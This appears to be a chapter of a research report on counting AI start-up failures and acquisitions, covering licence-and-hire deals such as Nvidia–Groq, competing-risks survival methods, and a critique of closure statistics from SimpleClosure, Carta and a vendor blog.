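Ashraf and colleagues counted 478 dissolved organisations on their list of British AI companies, but a dissolved company has not necessarily failed. A buyer that moves a start-up's staff and products into its own business often has no use for the start-up's registered company and lets it dissolve, so a profitable sale can look like a failure on the register. Investor databases can contain the opposite error, with a start-up listed as acquired when an administrator has sold its code for very little. To measure how often AI companies fail, a researcher has to establish what happened to the company after each purchase, then use statistical methods that treat failure and acquisition as separate outcomes.

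### What a purchase does to the count

A buyer may keep an acquired company running as a subsidiary, as SoftBank did with Graphcore, and the count should then stay the same. The buyer can also be the younger firm. *Icertis veterans reunite as AI startup HumanTronik acquires tech consultancy CloudMoyo* (Bishop, 2026) reports that HumanTronik, an AI start-up founded in 2026, bought CloudMoyo, a consultancy dating from 2015 whose chief executive stayed on. If a publisher now lists CloudMoyo as an AI company because of its owner, relabelling alone raises the AI count by one.

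A buyer may instead absorb the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's deployment arm, which helps businesses use AI, agreed to buy the applied-AI firm Northslope, according to Dina's *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026). If OpenAI merges Northslope's engineers into its own teams, the number of enterprises falls by one, even though the same people may keep doing the same work for similar customers.

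Sometimes the buyer keeps the team and shuts the product. In November 2026 Meta bought Conductor, an app for running several AI coding agents at once, for its Superintelligence Labs (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Conductor's users had 16 days before its cloud service closed, according to *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (AI Founders, 2026). The purchase was much like a closure for those users, though presumably a success for the founders. An acquihire, a purchase made purely for the staff, has the same effect on the count, though the buyer may never have wanted the product.

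In a distressed sale, a company that has run out of money sells its code, patents or customer list, then usually goes into liquidation with its debts. Whether official statistics should record a death depends on what the buyer took. Under the Eurostat–OECD manual, a closure counts as a death only if no other enterprise is involved, so it doesn't count if the buyer takes over the staff and the product, but it probably does if the buyer takes only the patents.

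Finally, two start-ups may merge. Two enterprises become one, so the count falls by one without any closure.

One purchase of each of these six kinds would lower a correct count of enterprises by five. Only a distressed sale necessarily involves a failing company, though a company bought for its staff may well be failing too.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Since 2024, large technology firms have also made deals to license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff, while the start-up continues to exist legally. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and paid the company a licence fee. Inflection used the fee to repay its investors, who according to press reports received about 1.1 to 1.5 times their money. The company appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

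The AI coding company Windsurf went through two deals within days in July 2025. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license its technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, a rival start-up, then bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. A database that records one buyer per company will list Cognition and omit Google's deal.

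The largest such deal is the one Nvidia made with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. Groq announced that its founder, its president and other team members would join Nvidia, and that the company would continue independently under a new chief executive, with its cloud service uninterrupted. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires Tech and Talent From Inference Chip Maker Groq* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying "We haven't acquired Groq".

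Judging by Nvidia's accounts, the Groq deal looks more like an acquisition than a licence. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year. Of that $17.0 billion, it recorded $2.5 billion as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any identifiable asset. American accounting rules allow a firm to record goodwill when it buys a business, but not when it only takes out a licence. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) still listed almost $4.0 billion of "accrued purchase consideration" for the Groq licence.

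US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that it had acquired Groq "in all but name", apparently to avoid a merger review. They cited a federal rule that bases the duty to notify regulators on a deal's substance if its form is a device to avoid that duty. They also argued that a licence to Groq's technology, which other firms can also buy, is worth less to those firms now that the engineers who would improve the technology work for Nvidia.

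After its deal with Nvidia, Groq raised $650 million, and by August 2026 it had closed a further round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. Nvidia took part in that round, so the valuation is not fully independent. Even so, it suggests that a business of some size remained, worth about a fifth of what Nvidia had paid for the licence and the staff.

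In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software that Poolside, an AI model developer, used to build models, and to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees. It also invested $1 billion in the remaining company, at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment. Poolside told its investors, who are to receive the $6 billion by the end of 2027, that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". This is easier to accept than the same claim about Groq, because Poolside's three founders stayed and the deal valued the remaining company at twice the price of the licence.

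Other buyers have continued the practice. In August 2026, Google was seeking the technology and staff of the start-up Mechanize, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

Official statistics would show hardly any of this. European business registers commonly treat an enterprise as the same one if most of three things stay the same: its controlling legal unit, its main activity and its location. Groq presumably passes this test, since it still exists as a company and kept its cloud service. Counting it as one active enterprise is correct, but a minister who uses the count to judge whether a country has an independent chip industry would miss the most important change of the year.

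### How registers and databases code each case

The table shows how each case is likely to be coded in a register such as Companies House and in an investor database such as Crunchbase. The last column shows how each case changes a correct count of enterprises.

| What happened | Company register | Investor database | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the company running | Active | Acquired | 0 |
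| Buyer absorbs staff and products | Active, then dissolved when the buyer closes the shell | Acquired | −1 |
| Buyer keeps the team and shuts the product | Active, then dissolved | Acquired | −1 |
| Buyer wants only the staff | Active, then dissolved | Acquired, or closed if nobody announces a deal | −1 |
| Distressed sale of assets | In liquidation, then dissolved | Acquired or closed | −1 |
| Two start-ups merge | Both active, one perhaps dissolved later | One acquired, one operating | −1 |
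| Licence and hire | Active | Operating, or acquired if an editor follows the press | 0 |

"Acquired" is the most misleading label because it applies to nearly every row. Investors and governments often treat acquisitions as successes, but a company gets this label whether it sold for ten times its investors' money or a tenth of it. Crunchbase's separate operating status helps if it is kept up to date, since an acquired company that is still active was probably not absorbed. The status does not give the terms of the sale.

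A register's "dissolved" status is a misleading measure of failure because it also covers companies absorbed by a buyer. If a sample contains 30 companies that their owners shut down and 20 that were dissolved after an acquisition, a researcher who counts dissolutions as failures will report 50, two thirds too many. The dissolution date can also be years later than the acquisition, because a buyer may leave the empty subsidiary on the register before closing it.

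"Active" is the right label for a company after a licence-and-hire deal when counting existing companies, but a poor one when counting independent teams developing AI. It is wrong for an absorbed company whose shell is still on the register, and makes the count too high by one until the buyer files the paperwork.

A single status field cannot capture all of this, so a publisher could record separately whether the legal company still exists, whether its activity continues (and under whom), and whether the buyer paid more or less than investors had put in. The price is often secret, but recording it as "unknown" would be better than implying that the acquisition was a success. For licence-and-hire deals, the publisher should also record how many staff left.

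### Start-ups that buy other start-ups

Mergers between start-ups are the least visible of these cases. *Uncovering the Black Box of Startup Growth* (Reifschneider, 2025) uses Crunchbase to identify 7,685 of them worldwide between 2000 and 2023, counting only companies that had raised venture capital. In the United States, they made up 14% of acquisitions of venture-backed start-ups in 2007 and 30% in 2023. Among AI companies, mergers between start-ups were 27.4% of all mergers and acquisitions in 2023, compared with 11.4% in biotechnology and 5.5% in financial technology. Reifschneider identified AI companies by keywords in their descriptions, so the AI figure has the same weaknesses as any keyword-based count.

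The average start-up bought by another start-up was 6.5 years old, and four in five deals involved a company with fewer than 100 employees. Deals this small often attract no press coverage and need no regulatory filing. When Reifschneider compared Crunchbase with LSEG Refinitiv, the deal database that academic researchers often treat as the standard, Refinitiv had only about a quarter as many of these deals. A researcher who relied on Refinitiv might well conclude that the companies in the missing deals had closed.

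Crunchbase updates a company's status retrospectively. For example, two start-ups, Confinity and X.com, merged in 2000 to form PayPal, which went public in 2002. Crunchbase then classed PayPal as public for its whole history, so the merger appears as a public company buying a start-up. Reifschneider had to work out each company's status at the time of each deal, which a dated snapshot would have preserved.

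Reifschneider argues that most start-ups need to reach a certain size before they can go public or attract a large buyer, and that two start-ups short of cash can reach that size by merging. Mergers between start-ups make up a larger share of all deals when funding is scarce, with peaks after the dot-com crash, after the 2008 financial crisis and in the early 2020s. Mergers of established firms, by contrast, tend to cluster when markets are strong.

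He also tested the idea with the collapse of Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, misled investors. After 2015, annual funding for start-ups with at least one female founder fell by about $0.8 million relative to other start-ups, and their probability of merging rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to the rest. This supports the view that a shortage of money causes mergers. However, the merger regression appears to include only start-ups that merged at some point, so it is better evidence of when they merged than of whether they did. Start-ups with a solo female founder lost the most funding but merged no more often than before.

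Start-ups that merge also do better later. Of those with a known outcome, 26.8% went public or sold to an established firm, compared with 8.2% of start-ups that never merged. Reifschneider accepts that selection explains part of this, since a start-up that another company wants to merge with is probably better than average.

Reifschneider's comparison of failures is weaker. It counts 91.2% of non-merging start-ups as failed, which would be about 265,000 companies, but he has failure dates for only 9,293 start-ups. Most of the rest probably just had no recorded exit, and some must still be trading. His survival curves, which run from each company's founding, have the immortality bias that affects truncated lists, because a start-up can join the merging group only by surviving until its merger. The gap between the curves is widest at five to six years, close to the usual age at merger. He takes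 this as a sign that merging helps, but the bias would produce the same pattern. Counting each company as merged only from its merger date would remove the bias.

Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026* (2026) reports that 421 start-ups on its platform, which many American start-ups use to keep track of their shareholders, sold themselves or merged in the first half of 2026. That was 16% more than a year earlier and the busiest first half on record. The figure covers start-ups in all industries. Carta doesn't say how many start-ups could have sold, so the acquisition rate can't be calculated from this figure.

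The same analysis suggests that the record is not purely good news. Companies with fast AI-driven growth find willing buyers, but thousands of start-ups founded before ChatGPT still carry valuations from 2020 or 2021 that nobody will pay. Investors interviewed by Carta advised the weaker start-ups to accept a lower price or merge with other companies. Some of the 421 deals are presumably the survival mergers that Reifschneider describes, which reduce the number of companies for much the same reasons that closures do.

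### Counting two ways out

After coding each exit, a researcher works out how common each kind is. Statisticians call failure and acquisition competing risks because a company can't be acquired as a going concern after it fails, or fail on its own after a buyer absorbs it.

Each route has its own hazard, the cause-specific hazard. It is the rate at which companies still independent at a given age leave by that route. The cumulative incidence is the share of the original cohort that has left by that route by a given age. In an invented cohort, 100 firms open together, and over three years 40 fail and 32 sell to buyers that absorb them:

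| Year | At risk | Failures | Acquisitions | Failure hazard | Acquisition hazard | Failed so far | Acquired so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 20% | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 14 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 32% |

At the end of the third year 28 firms are still independent. The two cumulative incidences add up to 72%, the share that left.

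When the data cover every firm for the whole period, as here, the cumulative incidence is a simple proportion. Real data usually contain firms too young to have been followed for three years. The Aalen–Johansen estimator deals with these:

F(t) = sum of S × (d/r) over all exit ages up to t

As in the Kaplan–Meier formula, r is the number of firms at risk, but d counts only those that leave by the route in question. S is the share of the cohort still independent just before each exit age, calculated with the Kaplan–Meier formula by counting both failures and acquisitions as events. Each term is therefore the chance of staying independent until that age, multiplied by the chance of then leaving by that route. For failure in the example, the sum is 1 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.40.

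Suppose that half of the 80 firms left after the first year are too young to have records beyond that point. That leaves 40 firms at risk in the second year, of which eight fail and four sell, and 28 in the third, of which seven fail and seven sell. Only 25 of the 100 firms are observed to fail, but the hazards are the same as before, so the estimator still gives 40%.

### What goes wrong when a purchase counts as censoring

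The ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimator overstates failure when acquired firms are treated as censored, as if they had dropped out of sight. In the example, survival against failure is then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 54%, which puts failure at 46%. The same method with the roles reversed gives 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 61%, which puts acquisition at 39%. The two estimates add up to 85% of the firms leaving, when only 72% did. Over a longer period they could add up to more than 100%.

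The six extra failures did not happen. The method adds them because it assumes that acquired firms would otherwise have failed at the same rate as firms that stayed independent. With failure hazards of 20% and then 25%, the ten firms acquired in the first year would have produced four failures by the end of the third year. The eight firms acquired in the second year would have produced two more.

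The 46% is the share of firms that would have failed if no firm could be acquired. This holds only if acquisition is independent of failure, meaning that firms that find buyers would otherwise have been just as likely to fail as firms of the same age that do not.

This is doubtful for start-ups. If buyers mostly pick strong firms, few of the 32 acquired firms would have failed without a buyer, and the failure rate without acquisitions is close to 40%. If buyers mostly pick firms that are running out of money, most of the 32 would have failed, and the rate could be as high as 72%. If 12 of the 32 sold cheaply because they had a few weeks of cash left, and the other 20 were healthy, 52% would have failed without buyers. The shortcut's estimate is then too low, even though it already includes failures that never took place.

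Researchers cannot tell from the data which of these is right, because nobody observes what an acquired firm would have done on its own. The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis showed in 1975 that any set of competing exit times is compatible with an assumption of independence, so a good fit to the data is not evidence that the exits are independent. Researchers can, however, gather more information about the sales. With prices or cash balances, they can treat the 12 distressed sales as a separate type of exit, and the same estimator gives 40% failed, 12% sold in distress and 20% sold while healthy.

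Estimating the cause-specific hazards does not require assuming that acquisition and failure are independent. These hazards describe what happened to the firms that were still active, and are the right measure for a founder who has reached the third year and wants to know the risk ahead. A government that wants to know what share of a cohort failed needs the cumulative incidence.

The difference matters when something changes one of the two rates. Suppose buyers become more eager and the acquisition hazard doubles in every year, to 20%, 20% and 50%, while the failure hazard stays the same. Failures over the three years fall from 40 to about 35, because more firms are acquired before they can fail. A study of hazards would correctly report that an independent firm's risk of failure had not changed, while a study of cohorts would correctly report fewer failures. A forecaster who saw only the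 cohort study might conclude that start-ups had become healthier.

Jason Fine and Robert Gray published a regression model for the second kind of question in 1999. *Rapidly Evolving Technologies and Startup Exits* (2022), a study of how start-ups leave the market, cites it. The Fine–Gray model keeps firms that have left by the other route in the group at risk, although they can no longer fail. In the example, the ten firms acquired in the first year stay in the denominator, so the failure rate in the second year becomes 16 out of 90 instead of 16 out of 80. In the third year it is 14 out of 74. Compounding the three rates gives 40% again, so the model links a firm's characteristics directly to its cumulative incidence. Its rates have no natural meaning for a firm that is still open. Researchers commonly report both kinds of result.

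### Exits from 6,000 venture-backed firms

Giot and Schwienbacher (2005), in *IPOs, trade sales and liquidations*, say they were the first to apply competing-risks analysis to venture capital. They used VentureXpert data on 22,042 investment rounds in 5,817 companies, about 93% of them American, from January 1980 to June 2003. For each round they measured the time until the company went public, was sold to another company (a trade sale) or went into liquidation. More than half of the companies had done none of these by June 2003 and were right-censored.

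The model measures time from the funding round, not from the company's founding, so the results cannot directly give a company's age at exit. Each of the three exit routes has its own statistical distribution, of a type that allows the hazard to rise and then fall. The model accounts for the company's industry and stage of development, the size of the round, the number of investors and whether the round took place during the internet bubble, which Giot and Schwienbacher date from September 1998 to April 2000.

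After a first funding round, the hazard of going public rose quickly, peaked after about three to four years and then declined. The hazard of a trade sale peaked after about seven to eleven years and then fell slowly. Giot and Schwienbacher conclude that investors try for a stock market listing first and that a trade sale remains available for much longer as a second choice.

Biotechnology and internet firms went public soonest, but internet firms were also the quickest to liquidate and biotechnology firms the slowest. The model's coefficients for first rounds imply that an internet firm reached liquidation in about 27% of the time a comparable biotechnology firm took, and about 41% of the time a computer firm took. Giot and Schwienbacher suggest that internet firms used up cash quickly, whereas biotechnology firms mature slowly and wait for regulators. An AI developer that spends heavily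 on computing may be closer to the internet firms, and an AI drug-discovery company closer to the biotechnology firms.

The bubble changed the mix of exits. The table covers companies that had left by June 2003, sorted by the date of their first round:

| First round | Exits | Went public | Trade sale | Liquidation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the bubble | 287 | 16.0% | 49.8% | 32.8% | 1.4% |
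| Outside the bubble | 2,437 | 36.3% | 53.5% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

The comparison exaggerates the contrast because companies funded in the bubble had at most five years to exit, while many of the others had a decade or more, so later trade sales of bubble companies are missing. In the model, which allows for censoring, companies funded during the bubble still reached liquidation in about half the usual time, even though average rounds were twice as large in the bubble ($13.4 million against $6.6 million). Today's large AI funding rounds may therefore not be a sign that the companies will last long.

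Trade sales were about equally frequent in the two periods, which fits Giot and Schwienbacher's account of them. Investors sell highly successful companies this way, but also disappointing ones, and sometimes loss-making ones whose technology is worth more to a larger firm than the liquidation value. The category therefore mixes successful and disappointing companies, which a study of failure most needs to separate. Giot and Schwienbacher's model also assumes that, given a company's history, the times to the different exits are independent. The estimated rates don't depend on that assumption, but reading them as the failure risk of a company that could not sell does.

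Location had a smaller effect. Companies in California and the north-east reached a trade sale roughly 11% to 14% sooner after a first round than companies elsewhere. Giot and Schwienbacher also write that companies in the South and Midwest liquidated much faster, but none of their regional coefficients for liquidation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The study's largest weakness is its source, VentureXpert, which had missed more than half of the failures in the audit by Maats and colleagues. The shares in the table imply only about 248 liquidations among 5,817 companies, or 4%, which is far too few for venture capital. Many of the companies that the study treats as still active had probably closed without anyone recording it. These companies lower the estimated hazard of liquidation. They also lower the estimated hazards of going public and being acquired, because a closed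 company stays in the group at risk but can do neither. This effect grows over time as closed companies accumulate, so it may explain part of the decline in listings after the fourth year.

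## How long AI companies last

Giot and Schwienbacher's database missed many of the failures they wanted to measure, and most research on AI start-ups has the same weakness. The best evidence doesn't have this problem because it comes from tax records that founders file before anyone knows which businesses will succeed.

### Businesses that began with a tax form

An American business generally needs an Employer Identification Number from the tax authority before it can hire anyone. *Starting Up AI* (Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas, 2024) uses applications for these numbers from 2004 to 2023 to study AI businesses from their earliest stage. The application form contains some information about the planned business (Dinlersoz, 2024, *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses*). The researchers searched this text for applicants who intended to develop or supply AI, or to use it in producing goods or services.

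The number of applications to start AI businesses held steady from 2004 to 2011, began to rise in 2012, rose further from 2016 and jumped in 2023. These applications were more likely than others to lead to a business with employees. The resulting businesses had higher revenue and paid higher average wages than other businesses. Their productivity per worker was similar, but a smaller share survived.

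This design solves two of the problems with lists of AI companies. An application stays in the records whatever happens to the business, so early failures are not missing. The AI label also dates from the application, so an old software firm that adds AI to its website cannot be counted as a long-lived AI company.

The lower survival rate is based on a much broader definition of an AI business than the British government's, which includes businesses that only plan to use AI. Businesses from the 2023 jump were at most a year old when the data ended, so the rate describes AI firms that started before ChatGPT had much effect. Some of the exits may have been sales, because a firm that a buyer absorbs may stop filing payroll returns under its own number.

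AI applications can produce more lasting businesses than other applications even if AI employers survive at a lower rate. Suppose that 16% of AI applications and 10% of other applications lead to an employer, and that 45% of the AI employers and 50% of the others last five years. A thousand AI applications then produce 72 surviving employers, and a thousand other applications produce 50. A forecaster needs both the share of applications that lead to an employer and the share of employers that survive, because a fall in the first can cancel a rise in the second.

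The study's performance measures also leave out most businesses. *Startup Dynamics* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, counts nearly 30 million registered American businesses, of which fewer than six million employ anyone besides their owners. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) points out that a successful business can remain founder-operated. If AI tools let more founders work alone, survival rates for employers will cover a shrinking part of the industry.

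The same paper cites a 2026 study by Marchesi and Tang that seems to contradict the Census result. They measured how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm in each industry. After the release of ChatGPT, firm formation rose by more than 10% in the industries where AI could help most, and the new firms were more likely to survive and grow. Both findings can be true, because most of those firms need not sell AI. A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write the business plan would count in their study but would not be an AI company.

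### How long new businesses of any kind last

An AI survival rate is hard to interpret without a figure for ordinary businesses. *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years* (2020) estimates survival for American establishments (individual workplaces) that opened between 1977 and 2016. The ranges reflect differences between opening years and between two estimation methods. The last column shows the yearly closure rates implied by the survival figures.

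| Age | Still open | Closed during the year, as a share of those open at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77–84% | 16–23% |
| 2 | 64–73% | 13–17% |
| 3 | 55–63% | 14% |
| 4 | 47–56% | 11–15% |
| 5 | 42–50% | 11% |

The risk of closing is highest in the first year and then falls. About half of new workplaces close within five years.

The nearest British figure, ONS's 38.4% for businesses born in 2019, is lower, but this does not show that British businesses are weaker. The 2019 cohort lived through the pandemic, and the British figures include businesses with no employees. The American figures count workplaces, some of which are presumably new branches of established firms, and a workplace can stay open when its owner changes.

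*Only the Bad Die Young* (2014), a study of restaurant failures in the western United States, compares restaurants with other common types of start-up. Custom programming firms were among the shortest-lived, with a median lifetime below three and a half years, whereas the American table implies a median of roughly four to five years for workplaces in general. Many programming firms are probably one or two contractors who close the business when they take a job. Some of the survival gap that Dinlersoz and colleagues found may therefore exist because AI firms are software firms, and comparing them with other software firms would help to test this.

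### Cohorts drawn from start-up databases

The most detailed study of individual AI start-ups is by Bahoo-Torodi, Fontana and Malerba (2026), in *Pre-entry experience and the heterogeneity in startup performance*. They followed 1,255 American AI companies founded between 1980 and 2014 until the end of 2020, and compared them by what their founders had done before.

| Founders' background | Start-ups | Failed | Acquired or listed | Still active |
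|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at an AI company | 107 | 4.7% | 14.0% | 81.3% |
| Came from a university, or from an industry that supplies or uses AI | 987 | 7.6% | 18.9% | 73.5% |
| No related experience | 161 | 14.9% | 4.3% | 80.7% |
| All | 1,255 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 75.1% |

Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues treated failure and successful exit as competing risks and allowed for founding year, funding, patents and the size of the founding team. Founders who came from an AI company had a 71% lower risk of failure than founders with no related experience. Founders in the middle group had a 40% lower risk and were 4.6 times as likely to sell the company or list it on a stock exchange.

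The comparison between founders is more believable than the overall failure rate. Every company in the study was founded at least six years before the end of 2020, yet only 8.3% had failed by then. That is 104 failures in 10,924 company-years, or just under 1% a year, while the lowest annual rate in the American table is 11%.

Most of the missing failures were probably never in the sample. Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues took 1,599 companies from Crunchbase, which started only in 2007, so left truncation affects most of the period. Because Crunchbase's early coverage was thin, they searched old patents and conference papers for more companies, but this added only 32. They also dropped 44 companies that were not mainly AI businesses and lost another 332 while checking who owned each company and tracing founders' careers, which must be harder for forgotten companies.

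The model's results are another sign that the sample is missing early failures. The estimated risk of failure rises with age and is about five times as high at ten years as at one, whereas in the American table the risk falls as businesses get older. The AI industry could differ from the general pattern, but a sample that lacks young failures would produce the same result. If half of all AI start-ups of that period had failed, there would have been about 2,300 start-ups in total, and the sample would have missed roughly 1,050 failures.

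Crunchbase marked only 3% of the study's companies as closed. The researchers looked up the rest in another database, CB Insights, then checked whether their websites still worked, and used the Internet Archive's saved copies to date the failures. This raised the failure rate to 8.3%, so Crunchbase had recorded little more than a third of the failures they found. Even the corrected rate may be too low, because an abandoned website can stay online for years.

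*From Ideas to Actions* (2026), which tests software for advising founders, used the same database to sort 37,569 AI-related companies founded between 2010 and 2024 into successes (4%), failures (43%) and ambiguous cases (53%). In its two test samples, 86% of the failures were companies that had shown "no traction", and 14% were recorded as closed. If the same split held for all the failures, about 6% of the 37,569 companies had a recorded closure. An investor can use the 43% as a measure of how many companies have not taken off, but should not use it to forecast how many will disappear.

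At the other extreme, PitchBook's *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026) gives a survival rate of 97.1% for consumer AI start-ups at Series B, usually the third large funding round. Companies at this stage have already survived their riskiest years and just received a lot of money, so the rate doesn't measure a new company's chances. Many of the rounds are also recent, and PitchBook often learns of failures late. The report gives the share of dollars lost to failure as 5.4%, nearly twice the 2.9% of companies that did not survive. If the two figures cover the same companies, the failed companies had raised more money than average.

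### What a closure service sees

The most quoted numbers on AI closures come from SimpleClosure, an American firm that start-ups pay to handle their wind-down. SimpleClosure reports in *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) that AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled in the first half of 2026. In the same period, they received 86% of the money invested in American start-ups ($355.9 billion of $412.7 billion). SimpleClosure infers from this contrast that an AI reckoning has not yet reached its data.

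The two percentages differ in what they measure, since a share of closures counts each company once, while a share of dollars depends mostly on a few giants. Suppose one AI company raises $86 million and 99 other companies share $14 million. If all 100 have the same chance of closing, the AI company accounts for 86% of the money and 1% of the expected closures. Actual funding is nearly as lopsided. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of all the money, and Anthropic's $65 billion round alone made up almost a sixth.

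Companies that closed through SimpleClosure had last raised money a median of 2.28 years earlier. Most companies closing in 2026 therefore last raised money around 2023 or 2024, and any closures among companies funded in 2026 will come some years later.

Measuring risk would require comparing SimpleClosure's 14.4% with AI's share of all the start-ups that could have closed through the service. If AI companies were 10% of that group, they closed at about one and a half times the rate of the others. If they were 14.4%, the rates were equal, and if they were 30%, AI companies closed at about 40% of the rate of the others. SimpleClosure's own records cannot show that share because they include companies only when they are closing.

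The denominator also has to be split by age. In this invented example, AI companies are more likely to close than others at every age, but most of them are young:

| | AI companies | AI closures | Other companies | Other closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years old | 900 | 45 (5%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Two years or older | 100 | 20 (20%) | 800 | 128 (16%) |
| All | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 1,000 | 136 (13.6%) |

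Within each age group, the AI companies close a quarter more often than the others, but overall they close less than half as often because few of them have reached the ages when closure is most common. Venture-backed start-ups usually begin with enough cash for a year or two, so their risk of closing can rise at first, unlike that of ordinary businesses. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that AI companies are safer, and would not expect closures to rise as the young ones aged.

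The same difference in age explains most of the gap in another SimpleClosure figure, the median age at closure, which was 2.30 years for AI companies and 3.78 years for the rest. Only one in five of the AI companies had incorporated before 2023, so the other four in five could not have been older than three and a half when they closed. A group of companies founded later will have a lower median age at closure even if its risk of closing at each age is the same.

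SimpleClosure's trend is also uncertain. According to its *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025), AI's share of closures was 17.7% in 2024 and 15.9% in 2025. It then fell to 14.4%. The 2025 report is based on "hundreds" of closures, and with 500 closures, chance alone could move a share of 14.4% by about three percentage points either way. The categories may also have changed. Business software sold by subscription rose from 7.7% of closures in 2025 to 27.3% in the first half of 2026. SimpleClosure believes that older software firms are losing out to AI, and it may be right, but such a rapid rise suggests that it also sorted companies differently. If so, the AI shares are not comparable either.

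The newer report says the first half of 2026 had the fewest AI closures in the company's history, but also explains that AI's share of closures fell because other closures grew faster. The first statement probably refers to the share, because if total closures doubled while AI's share fell from 15.9% to 14.4%, AI closures would have risen by about 80%.

Some AI companies end without using a closure service. SimpleClosure, which provides such a service, cites PitchBook data showing that purchases of AI companies for their staff rose from 181 in 2024 to 322 in 2025. The AI companies it closed also had more cash left, a median of $30,000 against $13,000, which SimpleClosure interprets as a sign that their founders had other options. A start-up bought for its staff has still stopped operating independently, so a falling share of closures could partly reflect a rising share of these sales.

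SimpleClosure reports that 24% of companies that raised at least $1 million in seed funding in 2023 went on to a later stage, compared with 55% or more for the years up to 2020. By mid-2026, the 2023 companies had had about three years to raise again, while the older ones had had at least five and a half. The gap is large, so it may partly reflect a real decline, but only a comparison at the same age would show how much.

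Carta has a better chance of calculating a proper closure rate because it has records of its customers from before they close. Carta's *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* (2024) reports 254 closures in the first quarter of 2024, 58% more than a year earlier. TechCrunch later published Carta's annual counts of American customers that left because of bankruptcy or dissolution, which were 769 in 2023 and 966 in 2024.

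Carta's counts cover closures in all industries, and they can rise because Carta has more customers. If the number of customers had also grown by a quarter, the risk of closure would have barely changed between 2023 and 2024, despite the 26% rise in closures. Carta counts only companies that gave closure as their reason for leaving, and it warns that many leave without giving a reason. Dividing closures by the number of customers at risk, separately for AI companies and other companies of the same age, would be much more informative than either year's total.

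### The 3,800 closures of 2025

According to a claim that circulated in 2026, 3,800 AI start-ups shut in 2025, about 27% of the 14,000 or more launched in 2024. CallSphere's *AI Agent Startup Death-Watch 2026* (2026), a blog post by a seller of AI agents, adds 1,800 closures in the first quarter of 2026 to reach a failure rate of about 40% in under two years. CallSphere stands to gain from the claim, since the post advises buyers to choose durable suppliers and presents CallSphere as one.

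The figure has no known original source. CallSphere credits its numbers to SimpleClosure, Crunchbase and TrueUp. The SimpleClosure report it lists does not contain the 3,800 and could hardly be its source, because the report covers several hundred closures, and 15.9% of those is at most about 160 AI companies. CallSphere's other listed sources are TrueUp's layoff-tracking page, a Crunchbase interview with SimpleClosure's founder and two blog posts.

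The post's examples are also weak. None of the three failures it names is a company that simply closed. They are Jasper, which the post says was sold for parts; Copy.ai, which merged with a competitor; and a voice-cloning feature of Descript, a company that stayed in business. The post also gives Jasper's peak valuation as $125 million, but that is the amount Jasper raised in 2022, at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

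Even if both counts were correct, dividing the 3,800 closures in 2025 by the 14,000 launches in 2024 would not give a failure rate, because the closures include companies founded in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. If half of the 3,800 had launched in 2024, that cohort would have lost 1,900 companies in 2025, or 14%. The calculation also leaves out companies that both opened and closed in 2024, which should count among the cohort's failures. Calculating a correct rate would require tracking the 14,000 companies by name and counting how many had closed by the end of 2025.

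A rate of 27% would not be alarming if it were true. Companies launched in 2024 were one to two years old at the end of 2025, and 16–23% of American workplaces close within one year and 27–36% within two. The 40% rate would be somewhat high for companies that were 15 to 27 months old in March 2026, but not extraordinary for software.

### Dot-com companies, followed from their business plans

People overestimated how many companies failed in an earlier technology boom. Researchers who studied dot-com companies informally asked people how many had failed, and most guessed around 90%, according to *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, a strategy+business article excerpted by CIO Index. The true figure was close to half.

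*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) starts with 1,142 funding requests sent to a single venture capital fund. The fund kept the proposals regardless of what happened to the companies, so neither success nor fame affected which ones entered the sample. The researchers included only internet businesses that had built a website with something for sale. Of the 788 that remained, 48% were still offering their service in 2004. Estimated five-year survival was 53%, after allowing for companies joining and leaving observation at different ages.

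Their checks were stricter than those of most AI studies. They used the Internet Archive to date each exit, and when a website still worked but had not changed for years, they treated the company as closed from the date of the last change. Such companies would have counted as active in the study by Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues, which accepted a working website as evidence that a company was still operating.

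The popular picture differed mainly because people had watched the stock market. American shares lost $4.4 trillion in value in 18 months, and the press covered the best-known collapses. But investors can lose nearly everything while a company stays in business, and only 14% of the 788 companies had received venture capital. Goldfarb and colleagues found no reliable link between venture funding and survival. Companies with venture capital had a hazard about 23% lower than the others, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

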